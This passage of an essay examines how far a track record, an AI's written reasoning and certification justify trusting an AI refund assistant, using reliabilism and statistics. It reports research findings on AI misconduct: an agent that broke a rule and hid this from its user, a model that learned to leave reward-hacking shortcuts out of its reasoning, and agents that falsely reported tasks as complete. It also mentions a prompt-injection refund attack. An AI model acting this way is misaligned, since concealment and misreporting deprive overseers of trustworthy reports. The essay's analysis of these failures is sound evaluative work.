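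The case also exposes a difficulty in Durán's definition, which counts a system as reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. The network's outputs matched the labels most of the time, so to avoid calling it reliable, Durán has to say either that matching the label isn't the same as being true, or that these photos weren't an appropriate range of cases. Both answers seem right, and both apply to refunds. For example, if the owner counts a refund as correct whenever nobody complains, the record measures how often people complain rather than how often refunds are correct.

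Durán adds that looking inside the network wouldn't have helped, because Wu and Zhang would then be justifying its output by the same functions that computed it. This argument is less convincing. The accuracy score they cited is outside evidence, since it comes from comparing outputs with labels. Durán also concedes in a footnote that a tool for explaining the network might have revealed that it ignored everything relevant to criminality. If so, looking inside could have exposed a mistake that wasn't visible in the accuracy score.

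### The case for looking inside

The rival view is that people are justified in believing an output when they can see how the system arrived at it. As Durán states it, someone has to show, directly or indirectly, the path that led the algorithm to the output, and the user needs reasons to believe that the algorithm took that path.

Someone who knows how a system works can sometimes tell in advance that it will fail. Durán describes a neural network, discussed by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for each patient. It rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. In the hospital records these patients did do better, but only because they received more intensive care. Counting correct predictions would never have revealed the problem, because the predictions were correct. A doctor who could see that the network treated asthma as a good sign would have recognised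 the danger immediately.

Ramón Alvarado argues in *Challenges for computational reliabilism* (2024) that features inside a system bear on its reliability, so outside indicators alone aren't enough to establish it. Schmidt and Blatt take up his point that users or their experts need some information about a system's workings to have any idea of "the sources and the nature of possible errors". This information matters even to an owner who intends to judge the system by testing it, because the owner can't test every possible request. An owner who knows that the assistant reads the refund amount from the customer's email would choose different tests from one who knows that it reads the amount from the order database.

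Computational reliabilism also seems to depend on knowledge of how a system works more than its defenders admit. To show that reliability indicators are nothing mysterious, Durán gives the example of a microscope, which people consider reliable partly because its makers applied the laws of optics in designing it. That is knowledge of how the microscope works. The case for BenevolentAI over its imaginary twin also rests on what its developers built into it. Somebody has to have this knowledge, though most users have it only second-hand.

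Durán and Jongsma reply that the tools for looking inside are themselves opaque. One such tool, LIME, builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one around a single case. If a program has predicted that a patient has the flu, LIME might indicate that sneezing and headache counted in favour and the absence of fatigue counted against. But the user has only LIME's output as evidence that the program reached its prediction this way. To justify believing that output, the user would have to look inside LIME, which would take another tool that needs justifying in the same way.

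This reply is right that an explanation needs justifying like any other output, but we can stop the regress by testing the tool that produces the explanations. Researchers can build a network that they know depends on a certain feature and check whether the tool finds it. If the tool passes many such tests, a reliabilist ought to accept its explanations for the same reason they accept any other output of a reliable system. Durán and Jongsma more or less accept this. They begin by saying that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later describe transparency as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box algorithm is reliable. It's hard to see how both can be true. It would be more consistent to treat a view inside the system as one more indicator of reliability, and to trust it only as far as its own record of being right justifies.

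### What a model's written reasoning shows

The easiest way to see inside an AI assistant is to read the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this text a boon for safety researchers, but its main reservation is that the text doesn't always reflect what the model is thinking.

A model's reasoning text can reveal things that the user would otherwise miss. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent taken from an official tutorial by Google and Kaggle. After one of the agent's tools returned something unexpected, the model acknowledged in its reasoning an unambiguous rule from its instructions and noted that it could safely refuse. It broke the rule anyway and concealed this in its reply to the user. Someone who judged the agent by its replies would have counted the task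 as a success.

Whether a model's written reasoning can justify reliance on the model depends on how often that reasoning leaves things out, which can change with training. Models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn rewards in training without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The model could therefore lower its penalty by not mentioning the shortcuts.

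During the training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

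This was one small run, and the percentages depend on how well Google's researchers could recognise a shortcut in a solution. They still allow a rough estimate of how much less likely a shortcut is when the reasoning doesn't mention one. Suppose an assistant takes a shortcut in 10% of its tasks and never mentions one it didn't take. If it leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, the chance of a shortcut falls from 10% to about 1.2% when the reasoning mentions none. If it leaves 36.4% unmentioned, the chance falls only to about 3.9%.

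The reasoning was still informative at the end of the run, when it mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts. An owner who reads "the customer gave no order number, but I'll approve it anyway" has learned something important. But an owner who finds no such admission can't tell how reassuring that is, because it depends on how the developer trained the model, and the owner can't learn that by reading more of the reasoning.

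Google's researchers noticed the silent shortcuts because they also examined the solutions. Judging the system by a tally of its successes would have missed the shortcuts, because shortcuts score well, so someone had to look at how the solutions achieved their scores.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models change. Cheng, who drew attention to the Google figures, notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what goes into their reasoning when a test requires it. A model with more control over the text is presumably also more able to leave something out. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it operate outside the usual sequence of steps. A model that does more of its work this way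 will leave less of it to read.

### Reasons that a user can have

If neither the record nor the written reasoning is enough by itself, the owner needs to know where else to look. Schmidt and Blatt think computational reliabilism gives too little help here, partly because it treats reliability as a property of the computer. But the theory is about when people are justified in believing something, and a person's belief also depends on how they interpret what the computer displays.

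One example is a rescue robot from the German research project KIARA, which can enter a building ahead of the police to look for hazards such as a dirty bomb. If the screen labels an object "door, 100%", an inexperienced officer may conclude beyond reasonable doubt that it is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. Both see the same output, but the second person has a more reliable way of forming beliefs from it.

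The robot's radiation map is a more serious example. The robot currently detects radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. Gamma rays may also mask alpha or beta rays. An officer who doesn't know this could assume that a blank area on the map is safe. Schmidt and Blatt consider the map reliable only when its user understands where it fails. They add that higher stakes require a higher rate of true beliefs.

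They also take the demand for reasons more seriously than the original theory did. On Goldman's view, the officer's belief could be justified even if nobody had any idea that the robot was reliable. But an officer deciding whether to enter a room can't judge the robot's reliability from outside the situation. A responsible user needs reasons to think the robot is reliable and must be able to give those reasons to others.

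Few users can work out such grounds for themselves. The KIARA robot includes software from an unknown number of developers, possibly hundreds. Schmidt and Blatt therefore argue that most users have to depend on certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and are open to criticism from other experts. Certifiers would need a document that Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts and how they interact, the problems the developers expect in particular uses, and what they have done about them. Certifiers could also run trials, as medical researchers do with drugs, and would have to check users' training as well as the machine.

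The owner can't see inside the certifier either, so this might seem only to move the problem. Schmidt and Blatt answer that people usually have reason to believe a good certifier, because in a liberal democracy journalists, competitors and other experts are free to expose a bad one. This is plausible for aircraft or medical devices, which have long been certified, but less clear for AI assistants. A certifier can't know every shop's returns policy, and if a developer replaces the model behind an assistant, a certificate for the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

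The owner is less helpless than the police officer, because no certifier has better evidence about the shop's ordinary refunds than the owner who checked them. But one shop's record can't provide evidence about rare or deliberate trouble. Schmidt and Blatt cite Pawlowski and Barman (2025), who argue that the four original sources of reliability are not enough when somebody may attack the system. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a system fail, such as a refund request with a hidden instruction to pay double. Ordinary robustness tests vary the input in ways that might occur by chance, whereas an attacker searches for a variation that works. Pawlowski and Barman therefore call for wider tests that continue while the system is in use.

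A record of 200 honest customers doesn't show how the assistant responds to a dishonest one. A certifier can help most here, because it can hire people to attack the assistant and collect reports from thousands of shops.

### From believing an output to permitting an action

These theories all concern beliefs. Goldman and Durán ask when a person may accept something as true, but the shop owner wants to know when to let the assistant send money. Durán and Jongsma say that answering the first question doesn't settle the second. They argue that reliable results are necessary, but not sufficient, to justify a doctor in acting on them.

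Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Even if the algorithm is reliable and the doctors believe it, some would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would think it safer to wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups accept the same output, but it isn't enough to decide which harm to risk. Durán and Jongsma conclude that people must stay involved in such decisions.

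A refund assistant that acts has no one in the doctor's role between its output and the result, so the theory needs several changes before it can apply.

One change is what counts as success. A belief is good if it is true, but a payment can't be true or false, so the nearest equivalent is that the assistant did what the owner would have approved. That includes paying the right amount and refusing requests that the policy rules out.

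Another difference is whose reasons matter. For Goldman, the owner could be justified without having any reasons. That makes little sense for a decision to hand over a task, because the owner is responsible for the decision and has to make it with the evidence available. So a version of the theory for actions might say that an owner is justified in letting an assistant do a certain kind of task if the owner has good reason to think that the assistant, together with the checks around it, would often enough do what the owner approves of, given how much harm an error could do. This standard doesn't require the owner to see inside the assistant, although doing so could provide some of the reasons.

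Checks affect what a track record measures. Schmidt and Blatt's cautious robot operator makes up for some of the robot's weaknesses, and an owner who reviews refunds does the same for the assistant. If the owner corrected a few amounts before the money went out and then recorded those refunds as successes, the 200 successes reflect the work of the owner and the assistant together. To find the assistant's own record, the owner has to go back to what it proposed before any corrections.

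Acting on a record can also change the conditions that produced it. Asthmatic patients did well because doctors treated them as high-risk, so a hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would soon have made it false. Similarly, the shop's customers sent those 200 requests when a person looked at every refund. If people learn that this has stopped, the next 200 may include requests that no one would have sent before.

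## How much a run of successes proves

The owner can calculate how much doubt remains after 200 refunds without a known error. The calculation assumes for now that all 200 really were correct and that the owner never had to change what the assistant proposed.

### Two estimates from one record

The failure probability, q, is the chance that the assistant gets the present refund wrong. The chance that it gets one refund right is then 1 − q, and the chance that it gets n right in a row is (1 − q)^n. If q were 5%, the assistant would get 200 right in a row less than once in 28,000 tries, so the owner can practically rule out a q of 5%. If q were 1%, it would happen about 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out a q of 1%.

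A common convention is to rule out any value of q that would produce such a good record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value, called the 95% upper bound, solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is about 1.5% after 200 refunds, compared with about 14% after 20. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the owner can estimate the bound as 3/n without a calculator.

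*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that a bound of this kind means a worse system would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. That is different from a 95% chance that q is below 1.5%. To work out how probable different values of q are, the owner also has to judge how probable they were before the first refund. Statisticians call this starting judgment a prior, and updating it with evidence is Bayesian inference.

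The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of q from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n successes, each value gets a weight proportional to (1 − q)^n, the chance that it would have produced those successes. The average of q under these weights is 1/(n + 2), which for 200 refunds is 1/202, or about 0.5%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use the equivalent expected chance of success, (n + 1)/(n + 2), to ask how far to trust a software development method that has always worked so far.

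The 1.5% and 0.5% figures differ because 0.5% is an average over all the values q might have, while 1.5% is near the top of the plausible range. The gap doesn't come from using two schools of statistics, since a uniform prior also gives a 95% chance that q is below 1.48%, almost the same as the first bound.

The owner can use the average to budget for errors, and should expect about five over the next 1,000 refunds. The bound is a reason for caution because it shows how high the failure probability could be despite the run of successes. At 1.5%, those 1,000 refunds would include about 15 errors.

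With the uniform prior, the chance that the next 200 refunds will all be correct is 201/401, or just over one half. Littlewood and Strigini found the same for software that runs continuously. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees the software run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of lasting another 1,000.

One error wouldn't ruin the record. If the owner had found a single mistake among the 200 refunds, the bound would be just under 2.4% and the average about 1%. It would then take more than 100 further refunds without an error to bring the bound back to 1.5%.

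### What has to be true for the figures to hold

The calculation assumes that the same system handled all the refunds, that they were similar to each other and to the next one, that they were independent, and that somebody noticed every failure.

If the developer replaced the underlying model after refund 150, the current model has handled only 50 refunds, and the bound for those is 5.8%. The owner may not know about the change. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend recording every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer be valid.

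The past refunds also have to resemble the future ones, so the owner may have to split the record by kind of task.

Independence means the outcome of one refund doesn't change the chances for the next. Suppose 150 of the 200 refunds were for the same faulty lamp. If the assistant got the first one right, it was likely to get the other 149 right too, so the 150 refunds are closer to one test than to 150.

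*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with two quantities, the overall failure probability and the chance that one failure follows another. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of refunds wrong, but its errors come in long runs, so that after one error there is a 90% chance the next refund will be wrong too. In this model, it would complete 200 refunds without an error about a third of the time. If its errors were independent, it would almost never do so.

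They also found that more successes can eventually make a cautious assessor less confident. They imagined assessors of a nuclear safety system who thought there was a 5% chance that test results were positively correlated, meaning that successes tend to follow successes. The assessors' confidence that the system met its target rose at first, then fell towards zero. The fall makes sense because a very long perfect run is also what you would see if the tests were too easy or if the person checking them couldn't recognise a failure.

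The result depends on always choosing the most pessimistic prior that fits the assessors' stated beliefs. An owner with ordinary doubts needn't become less confident with every correct refund. But after several hundred refunds with no errors found, it makes sense to ask whether the checks would have caught one.

### Errors that nobody notices

If the owner notices a share d of all errors, the chance that a refund leads to a known error is d × q. The 1.5% bound applies to this product, so the bound on q is 1.5% divided by d. That is about 3% if the owner notices half of all errors, and about 15% if the owner notices one in ten.

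This assumes the owner is equally likely to notice every kind of error. But if the owner learns of errors only through complaints, d could be close to 1 for underpayments and close to 0 for overpayments. The 200 refunds would then be good evidence that underpayments are rare, but almost no evidence about overpayments, the errors that cost the shop money.

A self-driving car's log may show that its safety monitor failed without showing whether the monitor raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. So the shop's owner should record, for each error, whether the assistant made a payment it should have refused or refused one it should have made.

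The owner could measure d by mixing 20 deliberately wrong refunds into a pile that an employee is about to check. If the employee finds 10 of them, d is around one half, at least for errors like those.

### Disasters too rare to test for

An error rate of 1.5% might be tolerable for small mistakes, but very costly ones have to be much rarer. An assistant that pays out a hundred times the right amount once in every 10,000 refunds would have a 98% chance of getting through 200 refunds without doing so. A clean record over 200 refunds therefore hardly helps the owner tell it apart from an assistant that never makes this mistake. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the owner would need about 30,000 refunds without such an error, which would take 150 years at 200 refunds a year.

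Engineers faced this problem long before AI assistants existed. Aviation rules required that catastrophic failures of certain aircraft systems happen less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone with no prior opinion of a system would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, more than 100,000 years, to give it even odds of lasting another billion.

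Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies at the same time would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

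*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the formula behind the 3/n rule to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because enough deaths would have to occur to estimate it. The same fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far.

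Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers and asked why anyone would test only 100 cars. By his calculation, 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the 400-year calculation was about whether to allow cars onto the roads in large numbers. A test with 100,000 cars would require making that decision first.

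Jones's point applies more strongly to software assistants, since thousands of shops can run copies of the same one and build a large joint record within weeks. However, those shops bear the risk while the record grows. They would also have to share their failures, and somebody would have to count the total number of refunds as well as the complaints. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI failures rarely include such totals, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

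### Adding other evidence

Some evidence about an assistant can predate its track record. The developer may have tested it, and similar products may have worked well elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence should count, but argued that for software it usually justifies only modest prior confidence, so combining it with a clean test record doesn't greatly improve the result.

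Zhao and colleagues later calculated how much the prior matters. They supposed that a company wants its driverless cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and asked how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as humans. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the company has met its goal needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million. The classical figure is 275 million.

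The same formula applies to the shop. Suppose the owner wants to be 95% confident that q is below 1.5%. An owner who was 90% confident from the start that the assistant makes at most one error in 1,000 refunds would need to see 53 correct refunds. One who started out only 10% confident of this would need 365. A record of 200 correct refunds is therefore more than enough for the first owner but not enough for the second.

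The formula always uses the worst prior that fits what the assessor claims to know. This prevents unnoticed optimistic assumptions, but no amount of testing can then support a bound lower than the goal. The first owner could issue a million correct refunds and still not conclude from this formula that q is below 1 in 1,000.

The result depends on whether the owner has good grounds for the initial 90%, and a salesperson's promise wouldn't be enough. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a driverless car could come from a separate safety system that stops the car when something goes wrong and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Similarly, a shop could have its payment service reject any refund larger than the original payment. The rule takes a few lines of ordinary code, which a programmer can check without understanding the language model. It makes the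 hundredfold overpayment very unlikely, whereas 200 correct refunds could not show that the overpayment was that unlikely.

Having a second AI system check the first is less reassuring than it might seem, because both can miss the same errors. Two systems that each miss 1% of errors would both miss only 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. But Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Pan and colleagues report recent evidence that agents built on the same model also tend to fail together.

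Evidence from before a change can also help show that a system is safe after it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through the winter and now has to drive in summer. In their example, an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter can use 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure in place of about 120 summer ones.

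A new version of a system can need a longer run of successes than the old one did. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that receives an update just after completing the 69 million miles it needed. The new version needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% sure that it is no worse than the old one, and about 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure. There were strong independent reasons to think the old version safe, but the case for the new one depends on a comparison that may be wrong. An owner in this position would do better to look for direct evidence about the new version than to rely on a vague belief that updates are improvements.

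### Records made of the assistant's own reports

The owner could get a longer record by running the assistant on 30,000 invented requests in a copy of the shop's systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and wrote that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible. The main doubt, they wrote, then becomes whether the test correctly distinguishes successes from failures. Nobody at the shop will check 30,000 refunds by hand, so the owner might be tempted to count the ones the assistant reports as done.

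In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described the problem with using a source's own reports to establish its track record. In his example, Roxanne's fuel gauge reads "full" one day, so she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days, she believes that the gauge has a perfect record and must be reliable. But she has never checked the fuel level any other way, and a broken gauge would have produced the same record.

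This is known as the bootstrapping problem. Stewart Cohen raised a similar worry in 2002 about knowledge that comes too easily. If you conclude that a table is red because it looks red, you can then infer that it isn't a white table under red light, even though such a table would look the same.

Both cases are awkward for reliabilism. Under Goldman's theory, if the gauge is in fact reliable, Roxanne is justified in believing each reading, even though she has no reason to think the gauge is reliable. Each step of her reasoning then seems sound, but the conclusion is hard to accept.

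Some philosophers defend reasoning of this kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston held that a track record can justify our belief that our senses are reliable, even though we need our senses to compile it. This is possible if we can use our senses before justifying our trust in them. Douven and Kelp (2013) argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that philosophers needn't reject all such reasoning, because fairly modest restrictions are enough to protect reliabilism from the objection.

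Alston's defence is most attractive where there is no alternative, since we can't check all our senses without using them. The shop's owner can check the assistant's reports against the payment records, and there is also a statistical reason to do so. If the assistant reports success whether or not it succeeded, the owner can't detect any of its errors from the reports, so d is zero. Dividing by zero gives no bound, so 30,000 reports of success are no better evidence than one.

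Real assistants fall between this extreme and perfect honesty. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 113 tasks, and only 44.9% of its claims to have finished were true. The stronger one, qwen3.7-plus, completed 290 tasks, and 80.7% of its claims were true. But the weaker agent declared failure 142 times, and the stronger one never did.

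The 80.7% chance that a claim is true mostly reflects how often the agent succeeds, but the value of a track record depends on how often failures come to light. The stronger agent failed 71 tasks and claimed to have finished 64 of them. An owner who counted every task without such a claim as a failure would notice only about one failure in ten. If a refund assistant reported its failures equally badly, 200 reports of success would give a bound of about 15%, not 1.5%. Refunds may be easier than these tasks, but that doesn't guarantee better reporting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found more false claims of success on easier tasks, where agents declared that they had finished after very little exploration.

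*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) shows how an agent can come to report success falsely. In one task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online store, and the researchers had made the website send a forged message that the request had succeeded. The model relied on this message and reported the task finished without checking the order's status. Across tasks altered in such ways, four of six text-based agents reported at least 99% of their runs complete, but between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. The tasks were designed to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often agents misreport ordinary work.

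Even a report full of true statements can mislead. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". The proposed change it was supposed to update stayed the same. The agent really had passed the tests, but they didn't check whether it had done what the user needed.

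Developers often use a second language model to grade an agent's work. This helps only if the grader can find errors that the agent doesn't report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that such graders tended to treat longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. If the grader sees only the agent's account of its work, the grade is not an independent check on that account.

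The owner can test a grader the way they would test an employee, by giving it refunds known to be wrong and counting how many it finds. To check the assistant's own record, the owner could pick 200 of the 30,000 test refunds at random and compare each one with the policy and the amount that actually left the account. If all 200 are correct, the bound is again 1.5%, however many successes the assistant has reported.

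## Which past tasks count as evidence for this one

The shop's next customer wants a partial refund in yen, but most of the 200 refunds on record were full refunds in dollars. To estimate the chance of an error this time, the owner first has to decide which of those refunds to count.

### One task, many classes

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, raise this difficulty against process reliabilism, Goldman's theory of justification. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. The process that produced her belief belongs to several types, which differ in reliability. Forming a belief by sight is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its leaves is more reliable. Her process also counts as identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, because the window pane is solid, and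 that type is generally unreliable.

All three descriptions are true of the same event. A single event happens only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate. Conee and Feldman call reliabilism "radically incomplete" because it doesn't settle whether Smith's belief is justified until reliabilists say which type counts.

The same difficulty arises in probability, where it is called the reference class problem, which Hans Reichenbach discussed in 1949. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the class of 60-year-olds, the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners. Each class has a different death rate, and it isn't obvious which one gives this person's chance of reaching 80. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, not just those that define it by frequencies. Bishop argued in 2010 that some version of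 the generality problem likewise affects every plausible theory of justification. The owner can't avoid the problem by rejecting reliabilism, because judging an assistant by its record already involves choosing a class of past cases.

The choice makes a large difference at the shop. Suppose three of the 10 unusual refunds were in a foreign currency, and none was in yen. The 95% upper bounds are then as follows:

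| Refunds counted | Number without a known error | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| All refunds | 200 | 1.5% |
| Ordinary refunds | 190 | 1.6% |
| Unusual refunds | 10 | 26% |
| Foreign-currency refunds | 3 | 63% |
| Partial refunds in yen | 0 | No bound |

The bound rises only because the smaller classes contain less evidence. An assistant that got a quarter of unusual refunds wrong would still get 10 in a row right about 6% of the time, so the owner can't rule out that error rate. The record doesn't show that this assistant is wrong that often.

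### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose the assistant gets 1 in 1,000 ordinary refunds wrong and 1 in 10 unusual ones. If 5% of refunds are unusual, its overall failure rate is about 0.6%. It would have a 29% chance of producing the shop's clean record.

The shop then starts selling abroad, and 60 of the next 200 refunds are unusual. The assistant is no worse than before, but the owner should expect about six errors in 200 refunds, which is five times the old rate. The running total would still look good, with 394 correct refunds out of 400, or 98.5%.

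The owner may cause such a shift without meaning to. An owner who has kept the awkward refunds may start giving them to the assistant because it has done so well on the easy ones. The owner would need a separate tally for each kind of refund to notice this.

According to *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), if you believe whatever an algorithm outputs, your chance of being right equals its accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". A success rate is therefore of little use unless you know which situations it covers.

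### Ways of choosing a class

Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several ways to choose which past tasks count as evidence. A good test of these methods is an assistant whose weak spots don't match what people find difficult. Suppose the refund assistant handles yen and partial refunds perfectly but often pays the wrong amount when the customer's email mentions a second price, such as what another shop charges. None of the first 200 emails mentioned one. A human clerk would ignore the second price, so the owner wouldn't think to treat these emails as a separate kind of task.

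In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues found weak spots like this in an image-recognition model that identified vehicles perfectly in their usual positions. When they rotated the vehicles, the model classified an overturned school bus as a snowplough and a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute. It misclassified 97% of the possible poses. That model is old, but Operator's missed minus sign was no easier to foresee.

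Mark Heller thinks context settles which class matters, since people use the word "reliable" every day without trouble. Conee and Feldman agree that this sometimes works. If Jones says he can start his old car by rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, or praying and turning the key, and then calls the way he just started it reliable, we know which type he means. But people rarely list the options like this, and they can be wrong about what happened. Jones might think Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in poor light when she recognised its song. Hawley's "normal circumstances", which according to Cath also depend on context, still leave open which class matters.

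Context helps the owner more than it helps the philosophers, because the owner is choosing a rule, such as "partial refunds may go out unchecked". The relevant class is all the refunds that the rule would cover, so the owner needs to know the failure rate for those refunds. Errors may still be spread unevenly within the class, and emails with a second price could turn up under any rule the owner is likely to write.

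Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are adequate statistics, but there may be no single narrowest class. The new request is both a partial refund and a foreign-currency refund, and neither class contains the other. Reichenbach saw no formal solution in such cases and recommended collecting more data on the overlap. The owner can do that by testing the assistant on 30 invented requests for partial refunds in yen. If the assistant gets them all right, the upper bound on its error rate for that class is just under 10%.

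If the class is too narrow, though, we can't tell luck from skill. Conee and Feldman imagine that Jones believes nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves with that many notches, the process of forming this belief from exactly this sight never fails, although the method is nonsense. Narrowing the class doesn't reveal the assistant's weak spot either, because even partial refunds in yen can include both emails that mention a second price and emails that don't.

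William Alston suggested using the type that corresponds to the process actually operating in the person's mind. This looks more promising, because the troublesome emails share a cause if the assistant takes the amount from the email instead of the order database. Conee and Feldman object that many types operate at once. Someone who boils a pot of water at sea level has boiled water at that pressure, boiled water, and boiled a liquid, and all three descriptions are physically accurate.

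The owner could accept several candidates if they all separated the troublesome emails from the rest. The bigger problem is that the owner can't see which process is operating. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) discusses a system that has learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as coughing and loss of smell. If mutations make those symptoms less common among infected people, the system will miss more cases. Its users could anticipate this if they knew which symptoms it relied on, but they may not know. Alston suggests the right sort of class, but the owner may be unable to identify it until something has gone wrong.

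Statisticians can avoid choosing a single class by combining evidence from several, a method called partial pooling. A crude version would count each ordinary refund as a tenth of an unusual one. The 190 ordinary refunds then count as 19, which makes 29 with the 10 unusual ones, and the bound for unusual refunds falls from 26% to about 10%. The tenth is hard to justify, because a statistician would normally estimate it from how much success rates vary between classes, and a shop with no known errors has no variation to measure.

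A developer with records from thousands of shops could do better. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when there are many predictions to make, but can't solve it for an individual case. It adds that no finite amount of data can check every possible way of dividing the cases. Pooled records would reveal the assistant's weakness only if a person or program compared emails that mention a second price with those that don't. Even then, if only a few emails mentioned a second price, pooling would raise their estimated success rate towards the much higher average.

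Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak", but they require a general principle that gives plausible verdicts on all beliefs without relying on any other view of what makes evidence good. The owner needs much less, and can often just try several sensible classes and see whether the decision changes. For an ordinary refund, the bound is about the same whether the owner counts all refunds or only ordinary ones. For a partial refund in yen, it ranges from 1.5% to no bound at all, which is a good reason to check the refund or run tests first. Robustness tests on real emails may also reveal weak spots that nobody has thought of.

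### What counts as the same assistant

Durán and Formanek assume in *Grounds for trust* that a process reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. This assumption applies to a new refund that closely resembles earlier ones only if the same process handles them all.

Pan and colleagues stress that an AI system in use includes data, tools, memory and human oversight as well as a model. They describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, even though no single part of the system seems to have failed on its own.

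The record of 200 refunds is evidence about the model together with its instructions, the returns policy it reads and the payment tool it calls. If the assistant keeps notes on past customers, it changes a little with every refund, even when nobody updates it. The results also depend on how people ask. If the owner always pasted in the order number and a new employee doesn't, the record is weaker evidence about how the assistant will do for the employee.

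Ratti and Zuchowski draw a comparison with medicine, where researchers often don't know how a drug works and so rely on trials to find out whether it works. A trial supports giving the drug at a certain dose to certain patients, not at ten times that dose. Similarly, the 200 refunds don't show that the same model would do well with different instructions.

The size of an update is a poor guide to how much of the assistant's earlier record still applies. Hatherley (2025) notes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that adding new training data can lower a model's accuracy, and that even training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't tell by inspection why a new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input.

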